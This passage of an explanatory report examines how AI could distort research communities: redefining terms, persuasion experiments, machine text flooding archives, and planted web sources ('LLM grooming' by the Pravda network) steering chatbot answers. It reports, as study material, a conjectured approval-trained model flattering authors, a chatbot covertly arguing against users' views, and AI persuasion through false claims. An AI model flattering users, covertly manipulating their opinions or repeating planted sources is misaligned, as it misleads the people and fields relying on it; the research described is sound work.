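Davis compares this to a sale of metal. A dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one version, the dealer is lying. In the other, the dealer uses "gold bar" to mean a gold bar or a silver bar with an odd serial number, which makes the receipt accurate. The buyer gets the same receipt and the same metal either way, and Davis sees no functional difference between the versions if the buyer also knows in both that a third of the "gold" will turn out to be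 silver. By the same reasoning, a dishonest author who kept the three-test definition of "robust" and lied about 60 results would produce the same list of 80 as the honest authors who relaxed the definition.

A reader objected in the comments that a boundary the speaker openly declares doesn't deceive anyone, because hearers can allow for it. Davis asked in reply whether lying also stops being deceptive once the hearer has allowed for how often the speaker lies. In defending the comparison with lying, Davis also conceded that the harm depends on what hearers know. Members who know that "robust" now means one test will expect half of the results to replicate, so the word is less informative than before but gives them no false belief. The change misleads only the members who still quote 90%.

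Davis also accepts that the best categories depend on what people want to predict. "Poison" is a very useful category for everybody except a chemist with no interest in human health, who would find it an odd grouping. A field could therefore have good reasons to drop a test, such as finding that it made no difference to whether results replicate. In the example, the tests did make a difference, since the newer results replicate much less often.

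In another comment on Davis's post, a reader points out that people can also shift a natural concept without redefining it, by adding new cases to one side of the cluster. Everyone then has to argue about whether the new cases count. Someone with an AI system could do this with little effort by filling a field's archive with competent one-test studies until such studies looked normal. Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Authors like to hear that their results are robust, so a model that developers train on users' approval might learn to call results robust too readily. The reward would have the same role as the engineer's stake in the supplier, though this is only a conjecture so far.

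While Davis's engineer moves a concept's boundary and leaves it there, a speaker can also keep two meanings of a word in use and switch between them. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that much AI vocabulary works this way. A polysemous word has several related senses, and they call its use strategic when it gives one audience a rich everyday impression while leaving the speaker a narrow technical sense to fall back on. Their name for this is "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

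"Reasoning" is one of their examples. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the paper that popularised the method, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is actually reasoning, but the paper's title states that the method "elicits reasoning". Another example is "alignment", which the public hears as a promise that AI systems will act in harmony with human values. In technical work it often means something much narrower, such as training a model to match recorded preferences. A developer can benefit from the reassurance the broad sense gives and, if challenged, claim only the narrow one.

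LaCroix and colleagues count a use of a term as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if the speaker does not intend those effects. They did not test how many readers misunderstand such terms. They quote the view that the terms do no harm as long as specialists talk among themselves. The problems begin when specialists use them with newcomers, funders and journalists.

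Strategic polysemy also weakens the protection that hearers have in Lewis's account, which is that they can object. A reader who objects to "robust" in a press release will be told, correctly, that the methods section mentions a single test. The objection then fails, and the word appears again in the next press release.

### Whether anyone can steer a meaning

Redefinition may be harder than all this suggests. In *Fixing Language* (2018), the philosopher Herman Cappelen argues that nobody controls how meanings change. He says that what a word applies to depends on how people first used it, how it passed from speaker to speaker and what the world around them was like, and that nobody can know all of this, let alone direct it. The linguist Rudi Keller, whose account Liapis and Panagopoulos adopt, similarly describes language change as an invisible-hand process, in which people choose words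 for their own purposes and together produce a change that none of them intended.

If Cappelen is right, a company or faction that tries to change the meaning of "robust" will probably fail, or cause a change it did not want. But the meaning could still drift, because slow switching happens without anyone directing it. His argument also implies that defenders could not keep the three-test meaning merely by deciding to.

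Cappelen's claim is too strong for some technical terms, because a small community with a recognised authority can sometimes change a word's meaning on purpose. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks changed accordingly. But the vote could hardly have worked in secret, since astronomers had to hear of the new definition to follow it. Someone who wants to change a meaning unnoticed therefore has to do without this kind of authority.

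An AI system used by most of a community's members might change the community's concepts unnoticed, because it could take part in nearly every member's drafting, reading and reviewing, which no past speaker did. Liapis and Panagopoulos observe that when many people draw on the same few models, their word choices are correlated at the source. Suppose a hundred members each shift the use of a word by one step. The net movement is typically about ten steps if their directions are random, because most of the shifts cancel, but a hundred steps if they all follow the same assistant.

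Small effects can also add up. If 2% of the phrasing in circulation gives way each month to a model's preferred phrasing, and none of it changes back, the share replaced after three years is

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 0.52

or slightly more than half, although no single month would look unusual. Readers are unlikely to trace the change to its source. Once a researcher has adopted a model's phrase, colleagues hear it as the researcher's own and give it the trust they give that person. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this provenance laundering, provenance being the record of where a text came from.

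This reply establishes influence, which is less than control. Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that generated text changes nothing unless people take it up and keep using it. A developer who wanted "robust" to mean one test would also need the model to use the word that way consistently, even on prompts the developer had never seen, and would need the methodologists not to object. Unlike any earlier propagandist, though, the developer could try several versions of a model, measure how users' wording responds and adjust. This feedback could bring influence closer to control, especially in a small field where most members use the same assistant. Members who use competing models, or who keep running into experiments that fail to replicate, would be harder to influence.

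Liapis and Panagopoulos say that there is no evidence yet that a community's concepts have changed in this way, and that researchers have mostly measured which words people use. They also insist on comparing any change with what would have happened without AI. Authors wanted their results to count as robust long before AI could help them write, so a field without AI might also have lowered the standard for "robust" to one test.

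## The view that people are hard to mislead, and the evidence on AI persuasion

Flooding and redefinition do damage only if readers believe a planted claim or accept a stretched use of a word. Some psychologists and political scientists think people do this much less readily than those who warn about these tactics assume.

### Open vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier sets out the best-known version of this view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier argues that our ancestors needed to learn from others without being exploited by liars, so people should have evolved ways of taking in useful information while watching for the harmful kind, which Mercier calls open vigilance. People check whether a claim fits what they already believe, and whether the speaker is likely to know and has any reason to mislead. They also weigh any argument offered for the claim, and a good one can persuade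 them of something they would otherwise have dismissed.

These checks lean towards rejecting claims. Mercier argues that impaired judgement, for example from distraction, makes people more stubborn, not more gullible. *Don't panic yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who on average were good at spotting false news but doubted true news too much. It also describes a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

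If Mercier is right, the hurried moderators of the flooded forum would reject more good posts by strangers rather than approve more bad ones. That would keep out false claims, but a research community also has to accept surprising results when the evidence is good.

### The case that the fears were overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, applied this thinking to generative AI less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They argued that misinformation was already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, very active group accounted for most of the consumption, and they sought it out, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. These people could already find all they wanted, so a larger supply would change little.

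They had a similar answer to the worry that AI would make misinformation more convincing. They argued that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see it. AI could also help reliable outlets. Because misleading content was so much rarer than reliable content, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh this benefit. They thought that tailoring messages to individuals added little, and that reaching people cost more than writing to them. They called it "entirely speculative" that chatbots would befriend people on social media and then mislead them, and set the possibility aside. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues now warn of something close to this.

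The argument about demand applies better to a national news audience than to a specialist field. Researchers who want competent work on a narrow question often can't find it in the existing literature. A planted paper that looks like such work reaches readers who avoid conspiracy sites. Simon, Altay and Mercier also credit the rarity of misinformation in rich democracies to the work of journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, whereas a forum may have only volunteer moderators.

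Sceptics can also point to history. Scholars responded to the flood of printed books with indexes, bibliographies, journals and reviews, and news organisations learned to work with photographs and film, which people have always been able to doctor. Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which each new medium sets off much the same overreaction. However, while printing made text easier to copy, someone still had to write it. AI removes much of the effort of writing, which once helped readers judge an author.

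The meanings of words have also always drifted. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and scientists kept the word after they had split the atom. Nobody was misled, because the experiments were famous and the textbooks explained them. This example is a good reply to anyone who treats every change of meaning as damage, but it is a weaker reply to the worry about "robust", because members go on quoting a replication rate that applies to the old meaning.

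Simon and Altay's later writing keeps the conclusion but changes some of the reasons. In 2025 they argued that the 2024 elections had proved them right, since the predicted AI disruption did not arrive and politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. By September 2026, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon accepted that chatbots can change minds and admitted that this would have been hard to believe five years earlier. The article cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 by traditional methods. Simon now calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and expects the difficulty of getting people's attention and changing settled views to limit what AI can do.

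### Warnings about persuasion tools

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, has described a much darker possibility, in which anyone can enter a conclusion and a target audience into a system and get back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Nobody could then join a discussion without risking losing their values. Dai also included "memetic warfare" in a list of ways that AI could lead to disaster. In this scenario, AI so intensifies the contest between ideas that spread by persuasion that all humans become "effectively insane".

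The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took up the idea in 2020 under the name "persuasion tools". These include chatbots that persuade people directly, coaches that tell a user what to say next, and programs that test which messages work on whom. Kokotajlo expected groups to gradually get worse at reasoning, rather than the world to go insane, while defences improved alongside the tools. Ideologies with better tools would keep their followers and win over those of their rivals, leaving fewer and stronger ideologies. Kokotajlo gave perhaps a 5% chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

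Kokotajlo also worried about individual communities. An outsider who obtained a group's chat logs and email threads could learn what its members find convincing and use that to design arguments against the group. Members could also use the same records on one another to strengthen loyalty, which would make an insular community even harder to correct.

Dai and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have discussed how such an attack might work. In the version Christiano analyses, an AI system drafts several messages that an ordinary person might write, and the attacker sends whichever moves the target furthest. Suppose each draft is equally likely to shift the target's opinion one point up or down. A hundred messages sent without choosing between drafts would typically move the opinion about ten points one way or the other. If the attacker instead sends the better of two drafts each time,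 three messages in four push the opinion up and the expected shift is 50 points, although each message on its own still looks like normal conversation.

Christiano thinks recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it, so a target with an equally capable AI system would notice the attempt. Dai replies that in philosophy neither the target nor the target's AI may be able to tell a good argument from a subtly bad one. Dai also worries that a filter that watches for manipulated people would treat an unexpected change of mind as a warning sign, so people might avoid changing their minds in public. Such filters would protect a research community from some attacks but leave it unable to learn much.

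### One open conversation

Researchers can measure how persuasive AI already is, at least in conversations they arrange. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

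| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
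| AI systems | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the average for AI. When the experimenters then made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without these limits, the AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely.

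Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Listeners whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of open vigilance, because people seemed to respond to the quantity of argument without being able to judge its quality.

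A defender of Mercier could answer that the listeners had little at stake and no record of the speaker's reliability. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In the fourth experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade listeners to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When listeners made a new donation decision some months later, the effect had disappeared, but the charity kept the money already donated. Likewise, a referee can reject a paper because of an AI's persuasion even if the effect lasts only an afternoon.

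People may also be less vigilant with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Every participant debated a language model, but some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in persuading something whose position seemed fixed. By this measure, a swarm of AIs posing as community members would meet more resistance than an assistant that is openly AI.

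Work on conspiracy theories gives the sceptics some support, since believers are supposed to be the hardest people to persuade. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) reports that belief fell by 20% and that the drop was still present two months later. The result has held up well in later trials. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of AI conversations. A 2025 follow-up found that the conversations work even when people think the AI is a human.

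That fits open vigilance, which predicts that a good enough argument will change people's minds. But in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Openness to argument therefore helps a community correct mistaken members, but it also lets others mislead them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation and chose its subject. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and the other usual features, and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government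 to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If these opinions are treated as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the campaign shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21. The uncertainty range for the campaign's shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect.

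One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more opportunities. But the views of people who did see the arguments also changed little. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third whose chats offered the fewest, with no sign of a larger effect. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although they kept using it as much as before.

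This is the best evidence so far for Simon's view that attention is the bottleneck. It is also consistent with Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that AI systems can out-debate people but can't make them listen. Linch gives more weight to the weak signs of influence outside the laboratory than to the laboratory results, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

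### From one listener to a community

A persuasive assistant has far more openings in a specialist community than a chatbot steering conversations towards basic income has in ordinary life. Members raise the field's questions themselves every working day, and may ask the assistant directly whether an argument holds. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to one group. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign on basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

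Specialists may be harder to persuade than these volunteers, since they know the subject and can look up a suspicious claim. They also have each other. Suppose a member who reads a false claim has only a 5% chance of spotting the error. If a hundred members read it independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170. This may be the best reason for confidence in a community, and it needs no individual member to be especially vigilant. It does need many readers. If a flood of papers leaves each one with two readers, the error gets past both of them about 90% of the time. It also needs readers who don't all rely on the same assistant.

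The averages in these experiments don't capture how people influence one another afterwards. A persuaded member of a field can write the review article that newcomers read or vouch for a weak paper, and a member who spots the manipulation can warn everybody else. Velez and colleagues also had their chatbot argue against each user's position, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a faction trying to capture a field would push everyone the same way.

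### Opinions and meanings

The covert campaign provides little evidence about redefinition, because the researchers measured agreement with a proposal and had to assume that its meaning stayed fixed. For example, 40 people in a hundred might favour paying everyone a basic income, and another 20 might favour payments only to the poor. If an assistant gradually got all of them to use "basic income" for both policies, 60 would say that they supported a basic income, though nobody had changed their mind about what the government should do. A survey would record this as persuasion. A change of meaning could also leave the survey result unchanged, if as many people came to reject the proposal in its new sense as came to accept it.

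Vigilance also works differently in the two cases. A user who reads that basic income would reduce poverty can check the claim and doubt its source. A researcher who reads "the result is robust" in a tidied draft may check the result without thinking about the word "robust", because the word is familiar and the sentence seems acceptable. Mercier's mechanisms could still expose the change in meaning if someone asked which tests the result had passed, but nothing in the sentence prompts that question.

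The chatbot also had few openings to raise basic income, so it had to steer conversations towards the topic, which made some users suspicious. An assistant that edits a field's papers doesn't have this limit, because the field's terms appear in nearly every draft. To test whether the assistant changes what members of the field mean by "robust", researchers would have to give them the same borderline results before and after months of using it, and ask which ones count as robust.

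## How much machine text has displaced human sources

A research field catches its errors only if enough members read each paper, so a growing supply of machine text could do harm even if every reader is hard to fool. Researchers have measured this supply much better than they have measured crowding out, in which human sources lose readers and writers.

### What happens when scientists start using LLMs

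*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of scientists' output. It covers 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million come from arXiv, which serves physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields. The rest come from SSRN, for the social sciences, law and humanities, and bioRxiv, for biology.

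Kusumegi and colleagues inferred who had used an LLM from the wording of abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. They counted a later abstract as LLM-assisted if its wording was close enough to that of the rewritten abstracts. An author counted as an adopter from the month of their first LLM-assisted abstract.

Adopters later posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had no such abstract. The gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv, among authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3% on bioRxiv, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. If LLMs most helped authors who had found it hard to write in English, some of the additional papers are human research that used to take longer to write up.

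The study also found that complex writing is no longer a reliable sign of quality. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without LLM help, but less likely to if they were LLM-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. On Freelancer.com, the signal from cover letters weakened but did not reverse. Referees may also mark down prose that sounds machine-made, which would produce the same pattern even if the research were equally good.

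Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence against crowding out in 246 million records of people opening arXiv papers. After Microsoft's search engine Bing added an AI chat in February 2023, visitors from Bing began opening books 26% more often, compared with visitors from Google, and also opened newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted LLMs also cited more books and slightly newer work. At least in that early period, AI search seems to have led readers to sources they would otherwise have missed.

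### The dispute over the output gains

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that the way the study dated adoption could show a gain where there was none. Suppose an author posts two papers a month on average, with random variation, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers, so it is likelier to be a month with few papers, and it averages 1.6. Later months average two again, so output appears to jump by 25% although the author has changed nothing.

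Renault and colleagues found a rise of about the same size when they searched for ordinary words such as "data" and "paper" as when they used an LLM detector.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the error is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They identified LLM adopters from their 2023 abstracts and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which avoids the artificially low month. Output had risen by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. The same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. The comparison has no control group, so the measured rise may include changes that affected everyone. Another test gave a gain of about 7%, which is probably an underestimate because its control group includes future adopters.

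The original figures of 24% to 89% are therefore probably too high, though some link between LLM use and output remains. That link may not be causal, since scientists who were about to write more may also have been quicker to try an LLM.

### How much text is machine text

Estimates of how much scientific writing involves an LLM range from about an eighth of papers to nearly all of them, largely because they count different things. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences that an LLM had substantially changed. By September 2024, that share was 22.5% in computer science abstracts on arXiv and 7.7% in mathematics.

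Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, counted papers in which an LLM had helped anywhere. They tracked 379 words that LLMs favour. On the trend of 2018 to 2022, for example, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every LLM-assisted abstract contained the word, the assisted share would have to be at least

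(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

The true share is higher because many assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Combining many marker words gives a closer estimate, with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showing signs of LLM help in December 2025. This estimate depends on human vocabulary continuing along its old trend, but people may have picked up some of the marker words from LLMs.

By contrast, NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025 contained a passage that the commercial detector Pangram classified as AI-written. Holzwarth and colleagues' figure for the whole of 2025 is 77%. The gap probably reflects the difference between editing and writing. A biologist who has an LLM polish a discussion section is still a human source who can answer questions about the experiment, so the 89% figure is a poor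 measure of how much human work has been displaced.

The share of machine text also varies widely across online platforms. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, puts it at around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn. The social media estimates come largely from companies that sell software that estimates whether a text was written by AI. The Wikipedia figure comes from a 2024 analysis of newly created articles, so it does not describe the whole encyclopedia.

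The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports Pangram's figures for April to June 2026 on the share of posts that its detector judged fully AI-generated.

| Site | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

In a sample of about a million posts, 98% of Reddit replies were human-written. The sample comes from users of Pangram's browser extension who agreed to share their data, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*. People who install an AI detector may not read the same things as everyone else.

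Gilbert, who moderates a history forum on Reddit, credits volunteer moderators for part of the gap between sites. People also write for different reasons on a professional networking site than in a hobby forum. If Gilbert is right, a site with a low share of machine text can still be receiving a lot of it. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, 300 of them machine-written, and moderators remove 265 of the machine-written ones. Machine text then makes up only 35 of the remaining 735 posts, or about 5%, but the moderators have had to find and delete more than a quarter of all submissions.

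### A surge in papers since late 2025

Submission counts avoid the problems of detectors. Contaldi (2026) analysed arXiv's monthly totals and found that submissions outside computer science grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, much as before, with no visible effect from chatbots. This does not rule out the productivity gains that Kusumegi and colleagues report. If researchers who write a fifth of all papers became 36% more productive, the total would rise by only 7%, spread over several years.

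Growth then accelerated sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after the release of AI models that could carry out long tasks on their own. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier. Mathematics papers without a computer science listing rose from 3,945 to 8,203 in one year. Growth also sped up in theoretical particle physics but slowed slightly in experimental particle physics. This pattern would be expected if AI had begun doing research that doesn't require physical experiments.

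The volume of submissions to arXiv has slowed human authors. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that good papers can be delayed "for days or weeks". These delays displace human work only mildly, since the papers still appear.

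Dietterich blames a relatively small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers. Contaldi's data for mathematics suggest a broader cause. About two-thirds of the growth came from more authors, and single-author papers rose from 1,142 to 3,049. The number of people with more than five papers in a month rose from 3 to 53, but prolific authors account for a minority of the increase. Both explanations could be right, since a few persistent submitters can take up much of moderators' time without producing most of the papers.

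### Bad papers and useful ones

Some of the added material is bad. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that in 2025, papers in four large collections contained about 147,000 citations to works that don't exist, assuming the trend up to August continued. The fake citations are mostly scattered in small numbers across many papers, so a moderator who deleted obvious junk would miss most of them. Submissions to the management journal Organization Science have risen 42% since ChatGPT's release while quality has fallen, according to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*.

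Other machine-written work is useful. Contaldi's paper provides some of the best evidence on the surge, and an AI agent gathered its data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi thinks this work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Because machine-written work can be useful, Avasthi (2026) objects to arXiv's new limit on submissions, arguing that it ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers have rather than to how much science people are doing. Contaldi's counts don't measure quality, so they can't show how much of the extra mathematics is worth reading.

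The maintainers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, experienced both kinds of flood within about a year. In September 2025 the project received three or four reports of security flaws a week and answered most within an hour, according to its lead developer in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Only a small fraction were valid. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports because so many were AI-generated junk, according to LWN.

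Better reports then replaced the junk. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities after the project reopened its reporting channel in March, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. By October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) called the reports "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". But around ten arrived each day during one stretch that month, according to Stenberg's weekly note of 24 October. In November, a scanning service the project had signed up for sent a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities.

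Better reports didn't reduce the workload, because maintainers have to fix real flaws as well as read about them. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded, and writes, "We aim to not drown." Valsorda, in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), argues that finding possible flaws has become easy and that the bottleneck is now working out which are real. Users of curl still benefit from the reports, since every fix makes the program safer.

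### What moderators report

Philip Cohen, director of the social science preprint archive SocArXiv, reports that it stopped taking new papers about AI models and the future of AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease pressure on its moderators. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case. Even sound papers on the excluded topics had to wait or go elsewhere.

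In 2023, Wikipedia volunteers formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove unsourced or badly written machine text. One article they dealt with gave a detailed history of an Ottoman fortress that never existed. To check such an article, an editor has to look up its sources, which may be real but irrelevant.

AskHistorians, the forum that Gilbert moderates, is for in-depth answers to history questions. Good answers take time to write, but Reddit's voting system favours whichever answers appear first, so a quick machine answer can take the attention that an expert's answer would have received. The moderators remove such answers. They used to judge only whether a writer knew the subject, but now they also have to judge whether the writer is human.

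Gilbert gives the clearest account of contributors leaving. Members increasingly accuse one another of using AI, and the accused are often real experts, in one case a famous historian. Moderators have banned real people by mistake, and Gilbert has seen people withdraw after a false accusation. Gilbert does not say how many, and moderators may notice a dramatic departure more readily than a gradual loss of interest. These people left because they were suspected of using AI, so some of the damage came from the attempt to keep machine text out.

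### Lost questions and lost readers

The strongest evidence that people are producing fewer human sources comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with Russian and Chinese question sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early ChatGPT was less helpful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen well below the level these comparisons predicted. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less, and votes showed no change in the average quality of posts, so the site lost good posts as well as weak ones.

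Flooding did not cause most of this displacement. Stack Overflow banned AI-written answers within days of ChatGPT's release, but its users left because they could ask a chatbot instead of other people, so a better filter would not bring them back. They may have got faster answers, but a private chat leaves nothing for the next programmer to find or correct and adds nothing to the public archive that later models learn from.

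In 2024, Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that Reddit's programming forums had not declined as Stack Overflow had, and suggested that social ties between members protected them. A specialist field whose members know each other may be more like those forums than like Stack Overflow, where many people came for a single answer.

Some human sources have also lost readers. A Pew Research Center study of Americans' browsing in March 2025 found that people clicked on ordinary search results less often when Google showed an AI summary, and rarely opened the summary's sources. Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't, so the summary may not explain the whole difference in clicks. Later that year, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had dropped, and attributed this partly to search engines that answer questions directly. It warned that fewer visitors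 could mean fewer new editors. People who read a summary may still be using Wikipedia's work without opening the page where they could correct it.

These losses are hard to reconcile with the Bing results unless AI search affects researchers and casual readers differently. It may send a researcher who wants the full paper to a wider range of sources, while giving a casual reader no reason to visit any.

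### Evidence that would settle the matter

A fall in average readership per paper would not by itself show that good sources are being lost. Suppose 4,000 mathematics papers a month get 50 readers each, and the number of papers then doubles while total reading stays the same. The average falls to 25. If nobody opens the additional papers, the original ones keep their 50 readers and the field loses only some moderators' time. But if readers spread evenly across all the papers, good work loses half its audience.

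To tell these cases apart, researchers would need ratings of quality that don't depend on how many people read a paper. Mathematicians could rate a random sample of papers from 2025 and 2026 without seeing the dates or authors, and researchers could then check arXiv's access records to see whether equally good papers had lost readers. They could also compare fields, because the surge was uneven. Contaldi found that submissions in differential geometry nearly tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, while those in numerical analysis and optimisation grew by a factor of 1.6. If flooding makes good work harder to find, highly rated papers should have lost more readers in differential geometry than in the other two fields.

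Forums could track members who had a long record of good answers before ChatGPT, compare how many leave each year, and ask those who leave why. They could also count the hard questions that still get a correct public answer. Losing only the easy questions that a chatbot answers well may give a forum's experts more time for the rest, but if hard questions also go unanswered, knowledge that used to enter the public archive no longer does.

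## Whether planted sources change what AI systems answer

A researcher who asks an AI assistant what the literature shows sees the answer, but not all the sources behind it or what others in the field think of them. If somebody has planted material on the web to influence that answer, the researcher may have no reason to suspect it.

Planted material can affect an AI system's answers through training or retrieval. In training, a model learns from text that includes a planted page. The page has no effect until developers train a new model on it, but the effect can outlast the page, and nobody can tell from an answer which page was responsible. In retrieval, an assistant searches the web when a user asks a question and writes its answer from some of the pages it finds. A planted page can affect answers this way as soon as a search engine lists it. Researchers have studied retrieval more because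 assistants usually cite the pages they retrieve.

### The Pravda network

The best-known test case is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), its roughly 150 sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, as The Decoder noted. Several analysts concluded that the network was publishing for AI systems instead of people, a tactic called LLM grooming.

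NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the chatbots repeated the false stories 33% of the time.

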